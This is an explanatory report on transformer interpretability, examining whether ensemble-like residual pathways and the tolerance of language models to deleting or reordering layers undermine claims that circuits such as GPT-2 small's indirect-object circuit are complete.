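# Do ensemble-like residual pathways undermine claims to have found complete circuits?

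## Circuits, residual connections and the argument against completeness

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Its main findings include circuits, which are small parts of a network that, according to the researchers who found them, each produce one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Many of the best-known circuits come from transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models.

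Other research has found that transformers lose surprisingly little performance when researchers delete a whole layer or swap two neighbouring ones. Some researchers conclude that a transformer works like an ensemble of many shallow networks whose outputs add up. If so, parts of the network outside any small circuit may also support the behaviour that the circuit is meant to explain. This would matter most if people want to rely on a circuit for safety, for example by monitoring or disabling the parts behind a dangerous behaviour.

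### Inside a transformer layer

A language model takes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Between input and output, the model keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and updates it at each layer. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 768 numbers, and each of the 12 layers has 12 attention heads and one MLP.

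Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head forms a query vector and compares it with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the weights sum to one. Researchers say that the head "attends to" positions with large weights. The head then takes the weighted average of the positions' value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head draws on, and the values and output matrix determine what it copies from them.

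An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. The units between the two matrices are its neurons.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, and this is what "residual connection" means. If h(l) is the vector that enters layer l, a(l, j) the output of head j in that layer and m(l) the output of the MLP, then

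h(l+1) = h(l) + [a(l, 1) + … + a(l, 12)] + m(l)

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running vector the residual stream and described it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Heads and MLPs "read" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding their output. The stream has many dimensions and a single head uses only a few of them, often 64 or 128, so two heads can write to it without changing each other's information. What a head writes stays in the stream for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

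The equation leaves out normalisation. Before each head or MLP reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size, and another step does the same just before the logits. Elhage and colleagues set this aside because normalisation can be merged into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scaling, and much of the later circuit research does the same. But the scaling depends on everything in the stream, so removing one head slightly rescales all the other contributions.

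Some recent models no longer use plain addition in their residual connections. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with "hyper-connections", which widen the residual stream into several parallel streams that a learned matrix mixes at every layer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses Attention Residuals, in which each layer's input is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with weights that differ from token to token. Peng, Rai and colleagues point out in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) that most interpretability methods implicitly assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several.

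### From the stream to a graph of components

Because every layer only adds to the vector it receives, the final vector in GPT-2 small is the sum of 157 terms: the original embedding of the token, the outputs of 144 heads and the outputs of 12 MLPs. The logits are a linear function of that sum, apart from the last normalisation, so researchers can estimate how much any one head contributes directly to a given answer.

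The terms are additive but not independent. A head in layer 9 reads a stream that contains everything the heads and MLPs of layers 0 to 8 have written, so its output may depend on any of them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) represents these dependencies as a graph. Wherever a function f reads a sum a + b, the graph has one edge from a to f and another from b to f. The nodes are the heads, the MLPs, the input and the output, and nearly every earlier node has an edge to every later one. The paper's figures imply about 32,500 candidate edges for GPT-2 small.

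The nodes can be heads and MLPs, single neurons, or "features", which are directions in the model's internal space that a second, specially trained network identifies. This report calls all of these components, meaning units whose output an experimenter can remove or replace. The choice of node greatly changes the size of the graph. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

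A circuit is a subset of the components in this graph, or of the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. The rest of the model is the circuit's complement. To run a circuit on its own, an experimenter switches off the complement, which can be done in more than one way, and looks at what the model still does.

### Removing and replacing components

Ablation replaces a component's output with something that does not carry the information of interest. The simplest version, zero ablation, sets the output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value. If a head always writes roughly the same vector, later layers may have come to depend on that vector as a constant, and deleting it disrupts their computation for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study.

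Mean ablation avoids this by substituting the component's average output over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another input, and is usually repeated over many inputs. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, both methods delete the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve what is constant. But mean ablation gives the rest of the network one average vector that perhaps no real input would produce, while resampling gives it real outputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that with resampling, the experimenter averages the effects instead of the activations. The two kinds of averaging can give different results in a nonlinear network.

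Resample ablation is one case of a broader technique, activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. It starts with two similar prompts: a clean one that brings out the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions:

- Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the model needed those activations.
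- Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, those activations were enough to restore it.

Noising and denoising can find different components. Suppose that component C passes on an answer only if both A and B supply it (an AND gate). Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring only one does not bring the behaviour back, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising one component at a time misses both. Now suppose that C needs the answer from only one of them (an OR gate). Corrupting one has no effect, because the other still supplies the answer, so a researcher who noises one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. Denoising finds both, because restoring either one brings the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda expect OR gates in real transformers wherever components work in parallel, and much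 of the dispute over complete circuits concerns such structures.

Path patching is narrower than patching a whole component. It sends a head's changed output to only one chosen receiver, such as the query of a particular later head, and keeps all other heads at their original values. This separates the head's direct effect on the receiver from any effect that passes through other heads.

### The running example: indirect object identification

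The circuit that later work has examined most closely is the one Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They asked how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John". They generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

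Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this kind of measure because components contribute to it roughly additively, as they do to the residual stream, and because it is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally, such as a head that only signals that a name should come next. A weakness is that the difference can also grow when the model gets worse at "John" without getting better at "Mary".

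Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They used path patching to identify the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. The replacement activations came from sentences that used the same templates but three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. Ordinary sentences from the task all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the clue that the model uses. The search ended with 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

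| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction Heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition with the help of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the last position and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
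| Name Mover Heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter little until someone ablates the Name Movers, then help to replace them |

The core of the circuit finds all the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. The S-Inhibition Heads do the discarding by sending two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from altered sentences. Reversing only the name signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing only the position signal reduced it to −0.99, which means the model favoured "John" on average.

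The 26 heads, counted only at the token positions where they act, make up 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. That figure excludes the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running in all their main experiments. They found that the model can't do the task when every MLP after the first layer is ablated. Their circuit therefore describes which heads matter while all 12 MLPs remain in place.

### The argument in four premises

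The argument against complete circuits joins the research on deleted layers to the research on circuits:

1. Transformers tolerate the deletion and reordering of layers.
2. This shows that they consist of many nearly independent paths.
3. A behaviour therefore also has support from routes outside any small circuit.
4. A circuit that omits those routes is incomplete.

The first premise is experimental. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in several families of language models, without retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy.

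The second offers an explanation that predates the language-model experiments. A path is one route from input to output, passing through some layers and skipping the others along the residual connection. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted and shuffled layers in image classifiers and concluded that the paths "do not strongly depend on each other". Lad and colleagues hypothesise that the same holds for language models. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argued that most layers of a language model make similar corrections whose errors partly cancel. They call this ensemble averaging and contrast it with composition, in which later layers build on the results of earlier ones.

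The third premise moves the argument from the whole network to a single behaviour. If many paths lead to the output and none depends much on the others, then paths outside a circuit presumably do the same work as the circuit, at least in part. Supporters can also point to direct observations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on Llama-2 7B in which several pathways write the answer token into the residual stream at the same time, each drawing on a different segment of the text. Chen and colleagues found pairs of circuits that share very few edges but both perform the indirect object task.

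The fourth premise is that a complete explanation must include redundant circuits. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary model that contains two identical, separate circuits and gives the right answer if either of them does. Someone who finds only one of the two can switch off the rest of the model and see no change in the behaviour, yet their account leaves out half of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore require a complete circuit to include both, and they devised a formal test for this requirement.

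Applied to their own circuit, the argument would be that GPT-2 small keeps most of its predictions when a middle layer is removed, so it must have many routes by which the names early in the sentence can influence the last word. The 26 heads cover only some of these routes, so the published account is incomplete. This reasoning doesn't depend on the details of the indirect object task. If it is sound, it counts against every small circuit in every transformer that tolerates the loss of layers, even before anyone has examined the circuit.

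## In what sense a residual network is an ensemble of paths

The idea that a transformer consists of many nearly independent paths comes from research on residual networks, or ResNets, a type of image classifier. Veit and colleagues showed that such a network can be rewritten as a collection of paths of different lengths, and they found that their networks were robust. Neither the algebra nor the experiments establish that the paths work separately, as the word "ensemble" suggests.

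### The unravelled view

A ResNet is a sequence of blocks, each containing a few layers. As in a transformer, each block adds its output to the vector it receives, so block 1 turns the input y0 into y1 = y0 + f1(y0). For a network with three blocks, one can start from the output and substitute backwards:

y3 = y2 + f3(y2)

y3 = y1 + f2(y1) + f3(y1 + f2(y1))

y3 = y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0)) + f3(y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0)))

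The input y0 appears eight times in the last line, and each appearance marks the start of one path to the output. One path skips all three blocks, three pass through one block, three through two, and one through all three. Veit and colleagues call this the "unraveled view".

A path can either enter or skip each block, so a network with n blocks has 2^n paths. The number of paths that pass through exactly k blocks is n!/(k!(n−k)!), the same as the number of ways to get k heads in n coin tosses, so path lengths follow a binomial distribution. In a network with 54 blocks, the average path passes through 27 of them, and more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35.

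### Deleting and shuffling blocks in image classifiers

Veit and colleagues ran their main experiments on a network with 110 layers in 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. For comparison they used a 15-layer VGG network, an older design in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before it.

Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block of the ResNet made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that also reduce the image's resolution, where the effect was modest. The error rose smoothly as the researchers deleted more blocks or swapped more pairs of blocks. They took this as a sign of ensemble-like behaviour, because an ensemble of separate networks also gets gradually worse as it loses members.

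The decline was smooth, but not negligible. With ten blocks missing, the error was about 20%, compared with about 6% for an intact network, and with 20 missing, performance dropped severely. Deleting ten blocks leaves 2^44 of the original 2^54 paths, or about one in a thousand. (The paper gives a factor of roughly 10^-6, which is a slip.)

To explain why a network still classifies most images correctly after losing 99.9% of its paths, Veit and colleagues looked at gradients, the signals that training sends backwards from the output to adjust a network's weights. They ran the whole network forwards, then sent the gradient back through k randomly chosen blocks and around all the others. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially as k grew. After allowing for the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all of the gradient came from paths with 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which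 make up only 0.45% of all paths.

Deleting blocks breaks a larger share of long paths than of short ones. By Veit and colleagues' formula, removing ten blocks preserves about a third of the paths with five blocks, 1.5% of those with 17, and 0.04% of those with 27. They also trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, so it never used a long path during training. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for a normally trained network. This suggests that long paths aren't needed for learning, but a normally trained network might still use them after training.

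The smooth decline doesn't show whether the paths are independent, either. A network in which each block slightly corrects a running estimate would also get worse gradually, even if every block depended on the previous block's estimate.

### Why separate paths do not add up to the output

In an ordinary ensemble, separate models each produce an answer, and a final step averages the answers or takes a vote. Removing one model doesn't change the others' answers. Veit and colleagues acknowledged that ResNets "are not strict ensembles", but some later papers used the comparison more literally. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes a ResNet as "a very large implicit ensemble of many networks". Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, call the analogy inexact because the paths share weights. The paths also meet inside nonlinear functions, a difference that matters more for circuits.

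A two-block network that uses single numbers instead of vectors is enough to show this. Block 1 computes f1(y) = −2y, and block 2 computes f2(y) = ReLU(y), which equals y when y is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input is 1, block 1 adds −2, making the running total −1. Block 2 receives −1 and adds 0, so the network outputs −1.

We can now compute the four paths separately. The path that skips both blocks gives 1. The path through block 1 alone gives −2, and the path through block 2 alone gives ReLU(1) = 1. The path through both gives ReLU(−2) = 0. These sum to 0, which is not the network's output. They differ because block 2 receives the sum of 1 and −2 rather than each value separately, and the ReLU of a sum is not generally the sum of the ReLUs.

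Deleting block 1 changes the output from −1 to 2, while deleting block 2 changes nothing. On this input, block 2 contributes to the output only when block 1 is missing. Someone who tried only the second deletion might wrongly conclude that block 2 normally contributes and that other paths compensated for its removal.

The final vector always equals the input plus the outputs that the blocks actually produced, here 1 + (−2) + 0 = −1. The 157 terms for GPT-2 small form a sum of this kind, which has far fewer terms than there are paths. The output is not also the sum of 2^n paths, each computed from the input alone.

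*The residual expansion*, a forum post about transformer circuits, proposed writing a transformer's output as the sum of every possible chain of heads and MLPs. A commenter objected that this fails even for one attention block followed by one MLP, because the MLP is nonlinear and cannot be applied separately to the two parts of its input. The post's author accepted the objection and asked what use there still was in viewing the network as separate paths. The commenter replied that researchers can intervene on individual paths to learn which ones matter for a behaviour, and that this doesn't require the output to be a sum of the paths. The author remained uneasy about the word "ensemble", since ablating one path could change the values that an overlapping path computes.

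The graphs that circuit researchers use, such as those in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), are based on the exact sum. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* calls this the "factorized" view and contrasts it with a "treeified" view, which draws every path separately. Both views describe the same computation, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them one by one is often impractical.

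### When a sum of paths is a good approximation

Another participant in the forum exchange suggested that the departures from linearity might be small. If every block were exactly linear, the output would be the sum of 2^n paths. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends this sum to nonlinear networks by replacing each block with a polynomial approximation. This gives a set of paths plus a remainder, which need not vanish as the approximation becomes more detailed. In some of the paper's experiments on language models, the remainder was small and the logits from the paths alone closely resembled the model's.

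Chen, Xu and colleagues also note that gradients do expand into exponentially many paths. By the chain rule, the derivative of the two-block network is (1 + f2′)(1 + f1′), which multiplies out into one term for each path. But even these terms depend on each other. In the example, f2′ is 0 because block 1 has pushed the running total below zero. At the original input of 1, f2′ would have been 1.

Dherin and Munn derived an explicit formula for what they call the implicit ensemble. They multiply each block's output by a number λ, so that block i computes z + λF_i(z). For an input z, the final vector is then

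z + λ Σ F_i(z) + λ² Σ F_j′(z)F_i(z) + terms in λ³ and higher powers

where the first sum runs over all blocks and the second over all pairs with i before j. The first sum does resemble an ensemble, since every block in it receives the same input and, if λ = 1/n, the formula averages their outputs. The second sum already departs from the idea of separate paths. It doesn't contain F_j(F_i(z)), the result of feeding one block's output into the next. It contains a linear approximation of block j, taken at the original input and applied to what block i produced.

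Such an approximation works when each block changes the vector only a little. In the two-block example, the formula gives 1 − λ − 2λ², which is exactly what the network outputs for any λ up to 1/2. For larger values, block 1 makes the running total negative, so the ReLU outputs zero and the true output is 1 − 2λ. At full strength (λ = 1), the formula gives −2, but the network outputs −1.

Dherin and Munn interpret their theorem as confirming the ensemble view, and say that adding depth is equivalent to enlarging the ensemble. Their training results suggest a limit to this view. ResNets with λ = 1/n, the value that turns the first sum into an average, were less accurate than ResNets with the larger value 1/√n. With 1,000 layers, accuracy was 81.5% for 1/n and 86.8% for 1/√n. They suggest that 1/n may too strongly suppress the higher-order terms, which describe how blocks interact.

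### Measuring how blocks interact

One can also measure the interactions directly, without assuming that they are small. In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran two trained image classifiers with every possible combination of blocks switched on. ResNet-18, with eight blocks, has 256 such combinations, and ResNet-34, with 16, has 65,536.

They first averaged the outputs of all 256 versions of ResNet-18, as a real ensemble would. The average had the same top choice as the full network for only 0.6% of images. Adding up the outputs instead did no better.

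Inclusion–exclusion does recover the full output exactly. It gives each set of blocks a term equal to the output with just those blocks on, minus the terms of all smaller sets within it. For two blocks, the joint term is the output with both on, minus the output with only block 1, minus the output with only block 2, plus the output with neither. Applied to the scalar example, this gives:

| Blocks included | Path computed alone | Output with only these blocks on | Inclusion–exclusion term |
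|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Block 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | (not additive) | −1 |

The joint term is −1 because the presence of block 1 lowers block 2's contribution from 1 to 0. If the two blocks were independent, the joint term would be zero.

In the trained classifiers, the joint terms were large and usually involved many blocks. Yan and colleagues squared the terms and added them up for each set size. The total was highest for sets of five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34. In ResNet-18, sets of up to three blocks contributed only about 14% of the total across all sizes. These figures don't show what share of the output each set size explains, because large terms can cancel. The method also uses networks with nearly every block switched off. These behave very differently from the trained model, which may inflate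 the terms for large sets.

In a further test of the formula for the implicit ensemble, Yan and colleagues scaled down every block's output without retraining the network. As the theory predicts, the interactions shifted towards smaller sets of blocks. But with the outputs halved, ResNet-18 made its original prediction for only 5% of images. A trained ResNet-18 therefore doesn't seem to operate in the range where blocks act almost independently.

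Yan and colleagues also asked whether a few interactions dominate for each image, so that the network in effect chooses a small set of routes for each input. They found that this was only partly true. For ResNet-18, the 64 largest of the 255 terms contained 94% of the squared total, but the largest 128 reproduced the network's prediction for only 88% of images, so many small terms still affected the decision. The largest terms differed somewhat between images, and more so between images of different classes, but most images shared a common core. Yan and colleagues call this "implicit soft routing". It offers little support for the idea that a handful of routes carries each prediction, which would have made small circuits easier to find.

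Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, applied the same inclusion–exclusion to language models, using groups of two to six neighbouring layers in seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families. For two layers, the joint term is the difference between what the later layer writes with and without the earlier one. They compared the size of each joint term with the size of the actual output of the group's last layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ratio for pairs rose from 0.30 before training to 0.54 at the last checkpoint they examined, and the ratio for groups of six rose from 0.02 to 1.40. The ratio can exceed 1 because it isn't a share of the output. It rose in every model and for every group size.

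To see whether the joint terms matter, Kim and Lim subtracted them from the residual stream as the model ran and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. For pairs of layers in Pythia-6.9B, subtracting the joint term multiplied perplexity by 6.6, while subtracting a random vector of the same length multiplied it by 3.0. Subtracting the joint term raised perplexity more in all 35 combinations of model and group size, though in Amber-7B the difference was often small. A random vector is a fairly weak comparison, since later layers probably ignore most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Still, the joint term would be zero if neighbouring layers worked independently.

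### Layers that average out each other's errors

Liu and colleagues describe ensemble averaging across layers rather than paths. If each of L layers approximates 1/L of the same overall transformation, and their errors are independent, the total error shrinks in proportion to 1/√L. Near the best possible output, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) depends on the square of this error, so it falls in proportion to 1/L.

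Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on about 200 data points from the Chinchilla language models. The part of the loss that depends on depth fell as 1/L^(1.2 ± 0.3), where L is the number of layers. In Pythia-410M, they found that the middle layers each rotate the residual stream by a similarly small angle for 99.6% of tokens, while the first and last layers rotate it much more. Small networks that they trained to imitate a deeper one showed the same pattern when the deeper network's layers had unrelated weights. They acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same results.

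This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kim and Lim's finding of strong interactions in the same family of models, because the two groups measured different things. Liu and colleagues measured the size and direction of each layer's update, but didn't test whether the update would change if another layer were missing. Several layers could all reduce the same error while each layer's update depends on how much of that error remains in the stream.

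Similarity between the residual stream at different layers is weaker evidence of redundancy. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, defined a measure that equals the number of layers if the stream is completely different after each one, and 1 if it never changes. For an idealised network of L layers that each write something entirely new, the measure is only 2L/(L+1), or 1.94 for 32 layers, because the stream keeps everything that earlier layers wrote. Of 16 real language models, 15 scored lower still, mostly because their layers' updates were correlated. Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding from such low scores that a model leaves its depth unused.

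*The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) shows mathematically how averaging and sequential computation can coexist. It covers ResNets with L layers and M units per layer, where a unit can be a neuron or an attention head. With suitable scaling, and after a fixed number of training steps, a very deep network approaches a limit in which it behaves as if each layer had infinitely many units. Part of the remaining error is proportional to 1/√(LM), the usual error of an average over LM random samples. The units become statistically independent in this limit, so each matters little. But the layers still run in sequence, with each unit acting on the vector that the preceding layers have produced.

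Liu and colleagues similarly propose that layers in language models may form groups, with averaging inside each group and different groups doing different jobs. Their example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which Pythia-12B should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted the name of the building and then restored the residual stream at one position and layer at a time. Two groups of layers stood out, an earlier one that seems to retrieve information about the Space Needle and a later one that extracts the city. In a model organised like this, the behaviour needs both steps in order, but several layers share each step. A circuit that assigns a step to only one of those layers would be incomplete, and deleting that layer alone might do too little damage to show that the step is essential.

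## What happens when transformer layers are deleted or reordered

A language model can usually lose a single middle layer and still predict ordinary text well, but similar models can fail at arithmetic, code and multi-step reasoning when one or two layers are missing. Tolerance of deletion is also weaker evidence for independent paths than it first appears, because layers that depend on each other can still be easy to swap or remove.

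### Deleting or swapping single layers

Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which ranged from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They ran the models on a million tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and compared each altered model's next-token predictions with the original's.

Deleting most middle layers did little harm, but deleting the first layer made the models spread their probability over a great many tokens and predict almost nothing useful. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer acts as an extension of the embedding, so the rest of the network can't process its input without it. In the Pythia models, swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive.

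In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. A little algebra shows why. Let g_i(h) be what layer i writes when it reads the vector h. If layer i runs before layer j, the result is

h + g_i(h) + g_j(h) + δ(i, j), where δ(i, j) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

The last term, the joint term δ(i, j), is the change that layer i causes in layer j's output. Swapping the two layers replaces δ(i, j) with δ(j, i) and changes nothing else. Deleting layer i removes both δ(i, j) and g_i(h), which is usually a bigger change.

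A harmless swap therefore shows that the two joint terms are similar, or that their difference doesn't matter, but not that they are zero. Suppose two layers each halve whatever error remains in the stream. Their order makes no difference, but the second layer always makes half the correction it would have made alone. Lad and colleagues conclude that some of the model's operations commute (their order doesn't matter), which is a weaker claim than independence.

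GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia. Lad and colleagues offer two possible reasons. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and probably encourages redundancy, and each GPT-2 layer has fewer parameters. The indirect object circuit, the best-studied circuit, comes from GPT-2 small, so it may belong to an unusually redundant family of models.

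A different test supports the same conclusion. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, found that neighbouring layers can nearly replace each other in GPT-2 Medium but mostly can't in Qwen3-8B, a newer model. The test overwrote one layer's weights with another's and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, which is zero if they are identical. The divergence was below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, it averaged about 1.1 over the 32 neighbouring pairs that gave usable results.

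In all of Garcia's tests, swapping two layers did no more damage than replacing one with the other, and in Pythia the difference in damage grew over training. The choice of test also affected which layers looked safe to remove. In Qwen3-8B, removing the layers chosen by the swap test did several times less damage than removing those chosen by the replacement test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests did equally well.

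### Deleting or rearranging several layers

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered larger stretches of Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and of BERT-Large, an older model with 24. They kept the first and last few layers in place, changed a growing number of the layers in between, and tested the models on standard benchmarks. For Llama2-7B, these included commonsense questions, science exam questions and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

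| Change to the middle layers | Overall result |
|---|---|
| Replace them all with copies of the centre layer | The worst change; scores soon fell to chance |
| Skip them | Gradual decline |
| Run them in parallel on the same input and average their outputs | Less damage than skipping, but a steep fall on GSM8K |
| Run them in reverse order | Less damage than running them in parallel |
| Run them in random order | Less damage than reversing them |
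| Run them in parallel, three times over | Among the least damaging, with random order |

Running the layers in parallel comes closest to a direct test of independence, since no layer in the group can use another's output. If the layers were fully independent, adding their updates would reproduce the original result exactly. But Sun and colleagues averaged the outputs, so a single pass through M layers applied only 1/M of their combined update. This may be partly why repeating the pass helped, and why the best number of repeats grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Sun and colleagues were considering a different explanation, that some layers may contribute only after others have produced the input they depend on. Their results are compatible with both this explanation and the effect of averaging.

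The failure of the copies shows that the middle layers have different functions, but it doesn't rule out an ensemble. Averaging works because the members of an ensemble make different errors, and copies of one member all make the same error.

The effect also depends heavily on which layers are removed. Kim and Lim removed four consecutive layers from Pythia-410M, which has a perplexity of 35 when intact. Perplexity rose to 127 without layers 12 to 15, and to about 16,000 without layers 5 to 8. In most of their models, removing groups of layers that interacted strongly raised perplexity more, but there were clear exceptions. In Pythia-1B, removing the pair of neighbouring layers with the weakest interaction raised perplexity from 30 to 233, while removing the pair with the strongest raised it only to 91. The damage can also depend on what a layer writes on its own, so removing a layer that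 interacts with its neighbours doesn't always do much harm.

### Do later layers use the results of earlier ones?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for dependence between layers in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time on ten GSM8K problems and measured how much each later layer's output changed. Because deep computations might be rare, they recorded the largest change over all tokens and problems rather than the average.

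Skipping a layer in the first half of the network often changed the outputs of later layers. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers but affected the model's final predictions about as much. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers perform "important, but independent" computations. When they skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect at later ones, the second half of the network had almost no influence, apart from a few layers at the very top. Late layers seem mainly to refine the prediction for the current token.

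This is some of the best evidence for the second premise, but it also shows that layers can be independent without being redundant, although the word "ensemble" tends to suggest both. The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B are largely independent of each other, yet skipping one affects the output.

Csordás and colleagues also found exceptions to this independence. In another experiment, they subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread further. Most pairs of layers showed little effect, but a few showed a strong one, sometimes between layers that were far apart. The researchers suggest that these few pairs include mechanisms similar to induction heads. If layers build on each other's output through only a few such connections, most layers could look independent while particular behaviours still rely on a specific sequence of steps.

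The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small has this form, since its Name Mover Heads in layers 9 and 10 depend on the S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8. All these layers are in the second half of the network, so late layers can build on one another, at least in that model.

The number of layers a model really uses is sometimes called its effective depth. If models compose results, they should use more layers on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this on harder maths problems or on questions that require more facts. They also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread similar processing over more layers.

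Other results are more mixed. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that GPT-2 and Pythia models use more layers for harder problems after fine-tuning on a relational reasoning task, most clearly when fine-tuning doesn't have to preserve their general language ability. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths also used more depth for later steps. Large language models may therefore use a fixed amount of depth because of how developers train them rather than because of a limit of the architecture.

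The size of a layer's update is a less reliable guide. Around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, updates become much smaller relative to the residual stream. But the stream keeps growing as layers add to it, so later updates tend to look small by comparison, whatever they contain.

### Composition, smooth refinement and averaging

Liu and colleagues consider a third way a model could use its depth, besides composition and ensemble averaging. In smooth refinement, layers take small steps along a continuous path, and a deeper model follows the path more accurately.

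Liu and colleagues expected that if layers worked by composition, easy tokens would stop changing early and a deeper model would add new kinds of layers to those found in a shallower one. In Pythia-410M, however, each middle layer rotated the residual stream by roughly 0.45 radians (26 degrees) for nearly every token, compared with close to 90 degrees for the first and last layers. The few exceptions hardly changed in the middle layers, and those they checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer rotated the stream less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

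Liu and colleagues conclude from this that composition doesn't describe most layers for most tokens. They looked at the directions of the updates to choose between the other two options. On a smooth path, updates from neighbouring layers should point in similar directions, but in Pythia the directions were only weakly related.

The two options also predict different relationships between loss and depth. With ensemble averaging, loss should be proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. With smooth refinement, each of the L steps has an error proportional to 1/L². If these errors are independent, their sum scales as about √L × 1/L², or 1/L^1.5, and the loss scales as the square of that, 1/L³. The exponent for the Chinchilla models is 1.2 ± 0.3, which is close to 1 and far from 3.

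They checked both predictions on their small imitation networks, which had no attention. The teacher had 128 layers and the students had 6 to 48. When the teacher's layers had unrelated weights, the exponent was close to 1. When they all had the same weights, which makes the teacher's path smooth, the exponent started near 1 and rose to 3 during training.

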